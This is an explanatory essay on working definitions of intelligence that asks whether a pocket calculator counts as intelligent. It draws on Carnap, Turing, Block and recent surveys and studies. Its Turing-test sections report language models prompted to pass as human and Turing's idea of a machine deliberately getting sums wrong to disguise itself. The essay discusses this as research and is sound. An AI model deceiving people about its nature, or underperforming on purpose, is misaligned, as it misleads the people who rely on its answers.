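# Working Definitions of Intelligence and Whether a Calculator Is Intelligent

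## What a working definition is for, and what a calculator does

Intelligence has no agreed definition. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have written dozens, which conflict even on simple cases. A working definition is one adopted for a purpose, such as building a machine or comparing animals. It is judged by how well it serves that purpose while staying close to ordinary use. The pocket calculator is a good test of such definitions because it does one kind of intellectual work, arithmetic, better than any person, but few people call it intelligent.

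Most people do not consider an ordinary program for sorting or arithmetic intelligent, as the computer scientist Pei Wang observes in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Wang does not cite a survey, though one would very likely find the same. This judgment is odd, since people long treated arithmetic as a mark of a good mind. In *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (2005), an exchange with the computer scientist William Rapaport, the philosopher Larry Hauser finds it ironic that thinkers denied minds to animals partly because animals could not do mathematical calculation, while people now deny minds to machines because machines lack the emotions and senses that animals have.

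Perhaps people stop saying a task requires intelligence once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler said, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." *Why We Keep Moving the Goalposts on Artificial Intelligence* (Gustafson, Goldberg and Gustafson, 2024) sets this line beside a poll of 1,527 American adults, in which only 31% counted navigation apps as artificial intelligence, against 61% for chatbots. The poll fits Tesler's line but doesn't confirm it, because it was taken only once, in November 2023, and nobody knows what the same people would have said before navigation apps became ordinary. People may also have learned from calculators that getting sums right takes far less than they had supposed. Refusing to call a calculator intelligent is a kind of prejudice if Tesler is right, but closer to a discovery if calculators changed what people know about arithmetic.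 To choose between these explanations, we need an account of what "intelligence" is meant to refer to.

### Reporting, stipulating, and something in between

A dictionary editor reports how people already use a word, but someone who stipulates a meaning assigns one that need not match earlier use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives the example of "raimex", a made-up word stipulated to mean a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, so nobody can object that raimexes are not really rational.

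Neither procedure helps much with the calculator. Dictionaries report too many uses. Grinnell College's *Definitions* (2007), a page of notes on the question, reproduces Merriam-Webster's entry for "intelligence", which lists "the ability to perform computer functions" alongside learning and understanding. A calculator arguably qualifies under the computing sense and fails the others. Stipulation makes either answer too easy to reach. *Definitions* points out that anyone can make computers intelligent by picking the computing sense, or unintelligent by defining intelligence as the ability to think like humans.

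A working definition keeps the central uses of a familiar word and lets its author decide the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩, which set theorists define as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. Under this definition, x is a member of a member of the pair, which no one had in mind when talking about pairs. Mathematicians accept this odd consequence because the definition guarantees what they need, that two pairs are identical exactly when their first components match and their second components match.

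Wang argues that AI researchers cannot avoid having a working definition of intelligence, even if they think discussing definitions is a waste of time, because the goals and tests they choose reveal one.

### Carnap's four requirements

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this sort of replacement "explication" and set out standards for it in 1950. The word he was trying to tidy up was "probability", which people were using both for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis and for how often something happens in the long run. His requirements for the new concept were these:

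1. Similarity to ordinary use. In most cases where people used the old concept, they should be able to use the new one. Carnap allowed considerable differences. People once counted whales as fish, and zoologists took them out because the narrower concept served biology better.
2. Exactness. The rules for applying the concept should be definite enough to tie it to other scientific concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, illustrates the direction of travel with "warm", which gives way to "warmer than" and then to a temperature in degrees.
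3. Fruitfulness. The concept should help people formulate many general statements, such as empirical laws or theorems.
4. Simplicity. The concept should be as simple as the other three requirements permit, so this one comes last.

A definition can do well on three of these and still be useless. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, imagines defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but has nothing to do with what anyone means by the word. Chen then uses Carnap's list to judge six serious candidates, including IQ scores, adaptation to an environment and the ability to predict. He also quotes Carnap's warning that asking whether a proposed definition is right or wrong "makes no good sense". It is better to ask whether the definition is satisfactory, and more satisfactory than its rivals.

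Wang had already applied the four requirements to intelligence. For him, similarity means that a definition can be neither too narrow nor too broad. If it does not apply to an average human being, it is about something other than intelligence. If it depends on specifically human biology or history, it rules out animal and machine intelligence in advance. If it is so broad that everything qualifies, it is empty, and Wang notes that most people would not call an arithmetic program intelligent. For exactness, he warns against defining intelligence through "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness" without first defining those terms. His version of fruitfulness is closer to engineering than Carnap's. The definition should help a research team decide which features of human intelligence their machine needs and which they can ignore.

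The requirements conflict, and Wang admits that each researcher weighs them subjectively. He proposes that intelligence is adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to his proposal, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, partly because that is closer to how people talk about animals and human experts. This reason appeals to similarity, a standard the two papers share even though they disagree about the definition.

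The common judgment that a calculator is not intelligent is therefore evidence against a definition that includes it, but not decisive evidence. Such a definition is less similar to ordinary usage, but it may make up for that on Carnap's other criteria, as the zoologists' concept of fish did. The loss of similarity is probably larger than it would be for a disputed case, because Carnap's method leaves authors fairly free to decide cases that usage leaves open, and usage mostly settles the case of the calculator.

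Peter Strawson, another philosopher, objected that to replace a troublesome concept with a cleaner one is to "change the subject". Carnap replied that many philosophical problems exist only because ordinary language is vague, so nothing of value is lost when a clearer question replaces the old one. His reply looks strong here, since people can agree about what happens inside a calculator and still argue about whether to call it intelligent. It is weaker if the person asking wanted to know whether the calculator understands or feels anything, because no definition of "intelligence" answers that.

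Intelligence, thinking, understanding and consciousness raise separate questions. Intelligence is, on most accounts, a capacity that comes in degrees. Thinking is an activity, or a family of activities, and Hauser uses "think" as a generic word for judging, reasoning, intending and the like. Understanding is a grasp of what words or symbols mean, which a system might lack even when its answers are right. Something is conscious if there is anything it is like to be that thing. Some writers use these terms interchangeably; the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, for example, refers to "thought, or intelligence". But in an experiment in *The interrelationship between concepts about agency and students' use of teachable-agent learning*, students rated a computer as more intelligent than Betty, an on-screen character whom students teach, but less likely to think.

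### Seventy definitions

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered seventy-odd definitions from dictionaries, professional bodies, psychologists and AI researchers. Four from psychology give an idea of the spread:

- Edwin Boring: intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. The calculator's standing then depends on who writes the test, and on a paper with nothing but sums it would be a genius.
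- Lewis Terman: "The ability to carry on abstract thinking." Numbers are as abstract as anything, so the verdict hangs entirely on "thinking", which is the kind of borrowing Wang warns against.
- Howard Gardner: the ability to solve problems, or create products, that at least one culture values. The calculator seems to pass, since plenty of cultures value correct sums.
- Alfred Binet: judgement, or good sense, including the ability to adapt oneself to circumstances. The calculator has none of this.

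The Columbia Encyclopedia's definition, also in the collection, puts "calculating" first in its list of what the general mental ability called intelligence involves.

Legg and Hutter think definitions of intelligence disagree less than they seem to. They find that an agent's success at its goals across different environments is a recurring theme in the definitions, and they base their own formula on it. A later survey by Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, gives them some support. It collected complete answers from 303 researchers in fields from machine learning to neuroscience. About 86% chose generalization (handling new types of data and situations) as relevant to their use of the word "intelligence", and about 83% each chose adaptability and reasoning. Fewer chose language understanding (57%) and consciousness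 (35%), so most of these researchers were willing to speak of intelligence without consciousness.

In the survey, 74% of respondents also chose problem solving, which the questionnaire explained as solving specific problems in a familiar domain. A calculator does this, so that criterion doesn't exclude it. But respondents could choose as many criteria as they liked, and choosing one did not mean treating it as sufficient. The results may also have been affected by the many people who answered the questions about their background but quit when they reached the ones about intelligence. Højer and colleagues suspect that these people found it hard to say what they meant.

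Some definitions don't require breadth. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) defines intelligence separately for each concept or task. Its example is the homing pigeon, which cannot speak or write code but can be trained in 15 to 30 days to classify slides of breast tissue with up to 95% accuracy. On this view, a machine that consistently translates better than a person is more intelligent than the person in translation. This seems to imply that a calculator is more intelligent than its owner in arithmetic, which sounds less shocking than "calculators are intelligent" because the claim is limited to arithmetic.

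### How a calculator adds, and how an abacus does not

A calculator stores numbers as patterns of high and low voltage, which engineers write as 1 and 0. In this binary notation, each column is worth twice the column to its right. Four columns are worth 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 7 is 0111 (4 + 2 + 1) and 5 is 0101 (4 + 1).

The circuit that adds a single column is called a full adder. It has three inputs: one digit from each number, and the carry from the column to the right. It has two outputs. The answer digit is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1. The carry is 1 if at least two of the inputs are 1. A chain of four such circuits, each passing its carry to the next, adds 7 and 5 like this:

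| Column | Digit of 7 | Digit of 5 | Carry in | Answer digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Twos | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eights | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Reading the answer digits from the eights down gives 1100, which is 8 + 4, or 12.

Many pocket calculators need one more step, because they store each decimal digit in its own group of four binary digits. The pattern 1100 is too big for a single decimal digit, so the circuit adds six (0110) and gets 10010. The leading 1 carries to the tens place, and the remaining 0010, which is 2, stays in the ones place. Another circuit then lights the display segments that form "12".

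The same four circuits in the adder add any of the 256 possible pairs of four-digit binary numbers, without any stored record that, for example, 7 and 5 make 12. A calculator with an eight-digit display can add any of ten thousand trillion pairs, almost none of which anyone has ever keyed in. *Young Children and Voice Search* describes research in which children aged 8 and 11 believed that computers already had the results of all possible calculations in memory.

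The same sum works differently on an abacus. Each rod of a Japanese abacus stands for a decimal place and has one bead worth five above a bar and four beads worth one each below it. To set 7 on the ones rod, the user moves the five-bead and two of the one-beads to the bar. There is no second five-bead for adding 5, so the user has to know that adding 5 is the same as adding 10 and taking away 5. She pushes one bead up on the tens rod and moves the five-bead away from the bar on the ones rod. The beads now show 1 and 2.

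The two devices differ most in how they carry. In the calculator, a voltage passes from one column to the next without the user doing anything. On the abacus, the user has to carry by moving a bead, and if she clears the five-bead but forgets the tens rod, the frame shows 2 until she corrects it. A calculator's user chooses the numbers and the operation and reads the result, but she does none of the adding.

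### Seven test cases

A definition that gives a reasonable result for the calculator might give an absurd one for something else. Applying it to seven cases makes that easy to see.

- An abacus, which stores numbers while its user does the carrying.
- A printed table of sums, which gives correct answers although nothing in it happens at all. Somebody did the adding before the table went to press.
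- A pocket calculator, which adds by rule and does little else.
- A phone with many apps. The New Atlantis retells a thought experiment by the legal scholar Tim Wu, in which a time traveller from 1914 questions a woman behind a curtain. She solves hard arithmetic problems in seconds, recites any passage of Shakespeare and speaks many languages. She has a smartphone, and the traveller has to decide how intelligent she is without knowing that. The phone covers far more ground than a calculator, but it may be only a box of separate calculators.
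- A cat, which cannot do sums but learns its way around and copes with surprises. In the survey by Højer and colleagues, more researchers called cats intelligent than called any of the artificial systems on the list intelligent.
- A language model, meaning a program trained on huge amounts of text that answers in text, like those behind today's chatbots. When Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *What do Americans think AI is?*, asked American adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, about three in ten named chatbots and 4% named the internet or technology in general, such as computers and phones. Researchers were cooler. Only 29% of those whom Højer and colleagues surveyed agreed that current systems of this kind were intelligent, which put the systems between ants and amoebas. They gave those answers between November 2024 and January 2025, and the models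 have improved enormously since.
- A person, who has to come out as intelligent on any acceptable definition, including a person who is hopeless at sums.

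## Intelligence as doing what would take intelligence in a person

The founders of artificial intelligence used people as their standard. Under a task-performance definition, a thing is intelligent if it does what would take intelligence in a person. A researcher can then put off defining intelligence, provided everyone can agree on which human activities require it.

The idea goes back to the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured that every feature of intelligence could be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". They hoped for machines that would use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". The definition that people usually quote from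 Dartmouth describes the problem as getting a machine to act in ways that "would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". It comes from a slightly later mailing list, McCarthy's *People Interested in the Artificial Intelligence Problem* (1956), which includes people who had already been to the workshop. The list follows the proposal in some copies, and writers tend to date the definition to 1955, as in *Passed the Turing Test* (2024).

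In a later and better-known formula, Marvin Minsky described AI as a science that aims to get machines to do "things that would require intelligence if done by men", in the wording that *A brief history of AI* (2021) gives. Writers usually credit the formula to a book he edited, *Semantic Information Processing* (1968). The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1990 version, which *Hybrid Intelligence* (2021) quotes, refers to machines that perform "functions that require intelligence when performed by people".

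Strictly speaking, these sentences define a research programme. Rapaport (2003), in *Two Contrasting Definitions of AI*, sums up Minsky's version as "using humans to tell us how to program computers", which leaves open whether to call the resulting computers intelligent. But such a definition is easily turned into a test for machines, as John McCarthy did. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012), he objected to the word "imitate" when an interviewer spoke of computers imitating intelligence. He related intelligence to the ability to do certain things, whether the one doing them is "human, or a Martian, or a mechanism".

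The case for the calculator is then very short:

1. Arithmetic takes intelligence in a person.
2. A pocket calculator does arithmetic.
3. Whatever does something that takes intelligence in a person is intelligent.

It follows from these premises that a pocket calculator is intelligent, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject a premise. (Hauser makes a similar argument about thinking.) Most people seem to reject the third premise. Minsky (1982) observed in *Why People Think Computers Can't* that most people agree computers do many things a person would have to think to do, but regard what the computer does as a superficial imitation.

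The definition does better with most of the other test cases. A language model passes, since writing a competent essay takes intelligence in a person. A cat passes too, if finding the way home across strange gardens takes intelligence in a person. The phone passes because it does many things that would take intelligence in a person. An abacus fails because its user does the adding. Someone who is very bad at arithmetic passes because of everything else she does.

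The Dartmouth wording may exclude the calculator, depending on whether "so behaving" refers to a single act or to everything a thing does. A woman who instantly multiplied two eight-digit numbers would seem clever. But if she did nothing else, never answered to her name and sat motionless until given the next digit, people would think she was ill. Judged on its whole behaviour, then, the calculator fails. A program that only plays chess would fail too, yet Claude Shannon, another of the four proposers, listed chess with proving theorems and writing music among the "most advanced human thought activities". The founders therefore probably had single tasks in mind.

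They do not seem to have counted sums among those tasks. Machines already did arithmetic in 1955, so it was no longer among the problems "now reserved for humans". In his part of the proposal, Nathaniel Rochester describes an "automatic calculator", meaning a computer, as following its rules "slavishly" and showing no originality or common sense. But the definition gives no reason to exclude sums, because a person needed just as much intelligence to do them in 1955 as in 1555.

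### Toasters and rabbit moulds

The first premise is less secure than it looks, because "arithmetic takes intelligence in a person" is ambiguous. It might mean that people use their intelligence when they do arithmetic, which is obviously true, or that nothing could do arithmetic without intelligence, which is a much bigger claim. In *Automated intelligence is not AI* (2020), which is about automation rather than definitions, the AI researcher Katja Grace collects examples of tasks that people use intelligence to do but that can be done without it.

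Early toast-makers presumably held bread near a fire and moved it according to how done it looked. A toaster holds the bread at a fixed distance from a predictable source of heat for a fixed time. People clean an oven by working out what kinds of dirt are in it and planning how to remove them, while a self-cleaning oven gets very hot. Carving a rabbit out of chocolate requires knowing what rabbits look like and how to move a knife to get that shape, but a rabbit mould already has the shape. Grace thinks nobody would call the mould artificial intelligence, though intelligence went into making it.

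Her explanation is mostly economic. People could get good toast by leaving a lot of bread at different distances from the fire and eating the slice that came out right. This takes almost no thought once someone has had the idea, but it wastes bread. People already have plenty of intelligence, and it is flexible, so they use it on whatever comes up. When the same problem keeps coming up, it becomes worth paying for an inflexible device that solves it.

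If the argument for the calculator works, a similar one seems to work for the mould. A defender of the definition can reply that the toaster doesn't do what the person at the fire did. She could cope with a dying fire or a thick crust. The toaster works only because someone has arranged for steady heat and a standard slice, which made the task easy enough to take no intelligence.

I think this reply deals with the toaster, but it also makes the calculator look more intelligent, because nobody made the sums easier. A calculator takes the same sums that a clerk would and carries from column to column much as a schoolchild does. A printed table of answers is the arithmetic equivalent of the rabbit mould. Like the toaster, though, the calculator needs someone else to prepare its work, since it can't decide that a problem about carpet requires multiplication.

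A stricter definition could count only tasks that require intelligence no matter who or what does them. This would exclude the mould, and perhaps the calculator. But to apply it, a researcher would need to tell whether a machine had done a task without intelligence. That requires knowing what intelligence is in a machine, and the human standard was attractive because researchers could use it without answering that question first.

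### How sums lost their standing

Schools taught calculation alongside reading and writing for thousands of years. In *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, the historian Lorraine Daston (2017) asks how it then "almost ceased to count as an intellectual activity". Her answer is relevant to the first premise, because people learned a lot about what arithmetic requires before machines did much of it.

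In the 1640s the French mathematician Blaise Pascal tried to sell a calculating machine, with little success. In the title of a letter to the French chancellor, he presented it as doing every sort of arithmetic by a regulated motion, "without pen or counters". Like other inventors of such machines, he was offering relief from tedious work. Calculating machines remained expensive and unreliable for the next two centuries, and they rarely made anyone think of machine intelligence.

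The work of the French engineer Gaspard de Prony suggests that long calculations may not take much intelligence even in a person. In 1791 he set out to calculate about 200,000 logarithms to at least fourteen decimal places. He had read Adam Smith's account of a pin factory, where each worker does one small part of making a pin, and he divided his own project in the same way. A few distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people trained in algebra turned those into long lists of additions and subtractions. Seventy or eighty workers who knew only elementary arithmetic then did the sums, in duplicate to catch errors. Prony noticed that the sheets with the fewest mistakes came mainly from workers with "the most limited intelligence".

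Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical calculating engines, often repeated that remark. He reasoned that if people could do the work almost mechanically, machinery could replace them. A manager's impression of his staff is weak evidence for this conclusion. It also reveals little about the seven or eight algebraists, whom Daston considers the people to focus on because they had reduced the mathematics to addition and subtraction. Prony's project does suggest that adding takes rather little intelligence once someone else has decided what to add.

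People who were brilliant at sums also lost prestige. Admirers of Carl Friedrich Gauss and André-Marie Ampère had told stories about their childhood calculations as early signs of mathematical genius. By the late nineteenth century, psychologists and mathematicians were insisting that Gauss and Ampère were exceptions, and calculating prodigies were appearing in vaudeville. Alfred Binet, the psychologist who identified intelligence with judgement, tested two prodigies in the 1890s. He had one of them compete against four cashiers from the Bon Marché department store, who were used to adding up prices in their heads. The prodigy lost to the best cashier at multiplying by small numbers but beat all four on problems with more digits. Binet attributed the prodigies' talent to memory and "force of attention", and thought they were otherwise unremarkable or even backward.

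A study of two prodigies and four cashiers is very small, even with the older cases that Binet reviewed, but it suggests that a person's skill at sums doesn't always match the rest of their intelligence. Skill at sums may still be a decent sign of intelligence in most people, because someone who can do long division has usually understood a teacher and remembered several rules. A calculator gets the same answers without having done either.

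Calculating was still hard for the people who did it. In 1837 British computers, a word that then meant people, rebelled against an extra hour's work a day, saying their normal hours were enough for "the oppressive and tedious application of the mind". Machines moved the strain to their operators. Around 1929 the head of accounting at a French railway thought operators could punch cards for calculating machines for at most six and a half hours a day, and for only fourteen days in a row each month. People had to concentrate to be accurate, because they made mistakes when their minds wandered. But by the 1920s, machines were accurate though nothing in them concentrated. Arithmetic therefore takes unbroken attention in a person but not in a calculator, and the same could be true of intelligence.

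Daston concludes that calculating machines did not come to look intelligent. They made human calculators look mechanical.

### The AI effect

Many AI researchers would recognise this pattern as the AI effect and complain about it. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) describes the effect as the tendency to assume that a task takes intelligence while machines fail at it, then to decide that it doesn't once they succeed. Tesler's shorter version is that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. This is awkward for a task-performance definition, since the list of qualifying tasks gets shorter each time a machine succeeds at one.

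One explanation is that people move the standard out of pride, to keep something for themselves. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes an experiment in which Monin and Santoro had about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of 20 traits is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated personality, morality and relationships as more essential than the other group did. These were traits in which people had seen machines as furthest behind.

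So hearing about AI seems to change what people think makes someone human. The experiment is weaker evidence about the AI effect in Gonçalves's sense, because its question was about being human rather than about intelligence. A reader could decide that morality matters more to being human than she had thought without changing her mind about whether chess takes intelligence.

The other explanation is that people discover that the task never needed intelligence. The mathematician Alan Turing described in 1948 how this might happen, in a passage that Gonçalves quotes. When we can explain and predict how a thing behaves, Turing wrote, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". One man may therefore call a machine intelligent while another, who has worked out its rules, does not. If the second man is right, learning how a calculator carries digits shows that carrying did not require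 intelligence in the first place.

Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term*, suspects that the word works like a "god-of-the-gaps", a god whom believers invoke only for what science has yet to explain. On this view, people stop calling a mental process intelligence once they understand it. That can't be a good rule, because it would also apply to brains. If neuroscientists explained step by step how a good doctor reaches a diagnosis, it would be silly to conclude that diagnosis takes no intelligence. Whether a process counts as intelligent should depend on what the explanation is. A calculator's workings are explained by a chain of identical circuits following one small rule, which leaves very little reason to call it intelligent.

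We should be able to tell pride from discovery. People who have discovered that a task needs no intelligence should stop giving other people credit for it, while people protecting their pride should go on admiring the people and make an exception for the machine. With arithmetic, they mostly stopped giving credit, as the prodigies in vaudeville found. Chess looks more like pride, since many people still think a strong player is clever, decades after a computer beat the world champion in 1997. They could reply that chess shows intelligence in people because of how people play it, but then they are no longer judging by the task alone.

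A change in the standard for intelligence is also more credible when people announce it before a machine has met the old one. According to Gonçalves, Turing was at first happy to use chess as a test of machine intelligence, but around 1949 his critics dismissed chess as bound by rules and asked for mastery of language instead. This was long before any machine played well, so they weren't making excuses for a defeat. Language models have now met that demand, and Gonçalves asks who would have claimed, before they did, that using language requires no intelligence. Anyone who claims it now needs a reason other than the models' success.

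Researchers could test this more directly by describing the same simple method for solving a problem to everyone, but telling some people that a machine uses it and others that a person does. Ratings of intelligence should fall by about the same amount in both groups if the discovery explanation is right, and more for the machine if the pride explanation is right.

The evidence favours the view that people discovered how little intelligence arithmetic takes, though snobbery probably also lowered its standing. Prony and his contemporaries called calculation mechanical when people still did all of it, so wounded pride about machines can't have started the decline in its standing. An interview in Phenomenal World describes astronomers at Oxford and Harvard hiring some of the first women with college degrees to calculate for half of what men earned, and links the fate of calculation to cheap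 labour as well as to better machines. Employers may have thought less of calculation because the people doing it were poor or female, but that isn't evidence of how much intelligence it took. Binet's results and the simplicity of the adding circuit are better evidence, because neither depends on who did the sums or what they earned.

### Superhuman at arithmetic

Some writers accept that a calculator is intelligent. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, for example, calls calculators already superhuman in arithmetic. As a claim about results, this is hard to dispute. It also makes "superhuman" sound less alarming, since people have used machines with superhuman abilities for decades. Someone who takes this view can add each new AI record to a long list of such abilities without denying that arithmetic was once impressive.

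But "superhuman" here only means better than people at something. In that sense, a crane is superhuman at lifting and a rabbit mould at making identical rabbits. To conclude that a calculator has superhuman intelligence, even in arithmetic alone, Kelly would need the stronger form of the first premise, that arithmetic takes intelligence whoever or whatever does it. The calculator's speed can't establish that premise. The Bon Marché cashier was faster than a prodigy at small multiplications, and Binet didn't conclude that the cashier was more intelligent.

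## Behavioural tests, and the difference between a rule and a table of answers

Arithmetic turned out to be a poor sign of intelligence, and any other single task might be too. A behavioural test can avoid relying on one task by letting a judge ask about anything. The judge's decision depends only on the answers, not on how the machine produces them.

The best-known test of this kind comes from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), which replaces the question "Can machines think?" with a question about a game. Turing reasoned that if the meaning of "think" were settled by how people use the word, the answer would have to come from something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. Carnap published his requirements for replacing a concept the same year, and Turing's proposal is close in spirit, although Turing said he was replacing a question rather than defining a word.

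In Turing's original game, an interrogator sends written questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will guess wrong as often as before. In the version people now call the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human being.

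The second player makes the test fairer. *The Turing Test*, a set of lecture slides for a cognitive science course, points out that someone who knows she is questioning a machine will tend to set a higher standard, and may fault it for being unable to write a sonnet, which most people can't do either.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this was a separate forecast about machines around the year 2000, though people sometimes treat it as the test's pass mark.

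### A sum with a mistake in it

Turing gives a few sample questions. The interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the player declines, saying it never could write poetry. The interrogator then asks the player to add 34957 to 70764. The player pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621.

The correct answer is 105721. The tens column carries a 1, so the hundreds column adds up to 9 + 7 + 1 = 17 and its digit should be 7. The printed answer has a 6 there, which is what someone would get by forgetting the carry. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* considers it unlikely that Turing left the mistake in by accident. Later in the paper, he discusses the objection that arithmetic would expose the machine, and replies that a machine programmed for the game would get some sums wrong on purpose.

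A pocket calculator would fail this game at the sonnet, because it has no way of taking in the request, let alone declining it. Its instant, correct answer to the sum would also reveal that it was a machine. Anyone who wanted to build a calculator into a machine that could pass would have to slow it down and spoil some of its answers, which is a strange requirement for a test of intelligence. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing says he doesn't want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, but his game does penalise a machine for being too good at sums, unless its builders disguise the ability.

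The calculator's failure doesn't prove that it lacks intelligence, since a cat would also fail, as would a clever person who couldn't read. Turing admitted that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble us if a machine can play the imitation game well. So passing can't be necessary for intelligence, though it might be enough.

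Turing may not have meant to propose a test. *The Turing Test* counts 37 uses of "game" in his paper, four of "test" and none of "pass", and argues that he wanted to expose people's prejudice against machines. Turing's friend Robin Gandy, quoted in Jack Copeland's introduction to a reprint of the paper, said it was meant less as a penetrating contribution to philosophy than "as propaganda".

### Machines that pass

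In earlier studies of the three-player game, judges spotted older language models more than 90% of the time. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, tested newer models. They recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each interrogator messaged a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Someone guessing at random would pick the machine as the person half the time.

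Some models received little more than an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a "persona" prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could identify a weak chatbot. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the later journal version, gives results for 1,023 games.

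| Machine | Persona prompt | Games in which the interrogator picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be the human nearly three times out of four. The students were harder to fool than the Prolific workers, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus life, but they still mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 69% of the time.

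Five minutes is short, so the researchers ran another 396 games that lasted fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used its successor, GPT-5, with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA won 17%.

A few instructions about slang and shyness doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, but it is hard to believe they made it twice as intelligent. Jones and Bergen reply that every machine needs some programming, and that superficial tricks can't fully explain the result because the model has to seem more human than an actual person. This is a fair defence of the claim that the models passed, but it doesn't establish that passing measures intelligence. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that the test may now measure humanlikeness.

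The interrogators' behaviour supports that suggestion. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they judged a witness human because it didn't know something, they tended to be right. Some judged ELIZA human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen thinks the models won partly by making mistakes as a person would, like the player in Turing's 1950 paper who dropped a carry.

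More recent results are similar. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, which has much less text to learn from than English. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. That is too few games to rule out a modest ability to spot the machine, and the software also helped the model by telling it to write about as many words as the human had. Still, when judges relied on language, especially slang and colloquial Finnish, they were wrong more often than right.

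A judge might fail to tell a machine's writing from a person's because the two really are alike, or because she misses differences that are there. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tried to separate these possibilities. They collected people's and models' short written answers to questions about stories involving things such as irony and deception. Judges then saw one answer of each kind and had to pick out the AI's or, in other trials, the human's. The researchers scored the judges with d′, a measure on which 0 means no ability to tell the two apart.

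People scored 1.36 at picking out GPT-4's answers but only 0.77 at picking out GPT-5's. GPT-5 scored 2.09 when it judged GPT-5's answers. A simple statistical model separated GPT-5's answers from people's with about 92% accuracy, using features such as punctuation and typing errors, so people missed many detectable differences. These were single written answers rather than conversations, but the result is a problem for definitions of intelligence based on whether a machine can fool its judge. Under such a definition, GPT-5 would count as more intelligent when a person judged its answers than when another copy of GPT-5 judged the same answers.

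### Intelligence as what the tests test

An IQ test avoids this problem by replacing the judge with an answer key. In 1923, Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what the tests test, so that intelligence is the score and nothing more. He meant this as a starting point for discussing test results, and he knew that the everyday word covers much more. His definition meets Carnap's requirement of exactness very well, and a researcher can apply it to a machine without doing any philosophy.

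In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of under a thousand lines that handled common types of IQ question, such as continuing a series of numbers. Simple arithmetic is enough for some series. Given 3, 7, 11, 15, a program can subtract each number from the next, find that the difference is always 4, and answer 19. Their program scored near the human average of 100 on several published tests, though well below it on some others.

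Taken literally, Boring's definition makes this short script about as intelligent as an ordinary person. Few people would accept that, with good reason. Psychologists care about the scores because people who do well on IQ tests also tend to do well at other things, such as learning at school. The program could do none of those things, so its score didn't indicate any wider ability, just as a calculator's correct sums don't.

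A defender of IQ tests could say that a machine's score means nothing because the tests' designers checked them only on people. This is reasonable, but it gives up Boring's definition, because if a score counts only when it goes along with other abilities, intelligence is something more than the score.

### Block's table of every conversation

Sanghi and Dowe's program still had to work out its answers. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that would pass a conversational test without working out anything. It would use a lookup table, a store of ready-made answers, one for each possible question. His argument goes roughly like this:

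1. A test ends after a fixed time, say an hour, and people can type only so fast. The number of possible conversations is therefore finite, though enormous.
2. Programmers with unlimited time could go through them all and keep those in which the machine's side of the conversation makes sense.
3. A machine could store these. Whenever the judge typed something, it would find a stored conversation that began in exactly the way this one had, and send the next line.
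4. Such a machine would converse as sensibly as the programmers who chose the lines. It could refer back to what the judge had said earlier, because each entry is a whole conversation.
5. All it does is look things up, so it has no intelligence. Block compared it to a toaster.
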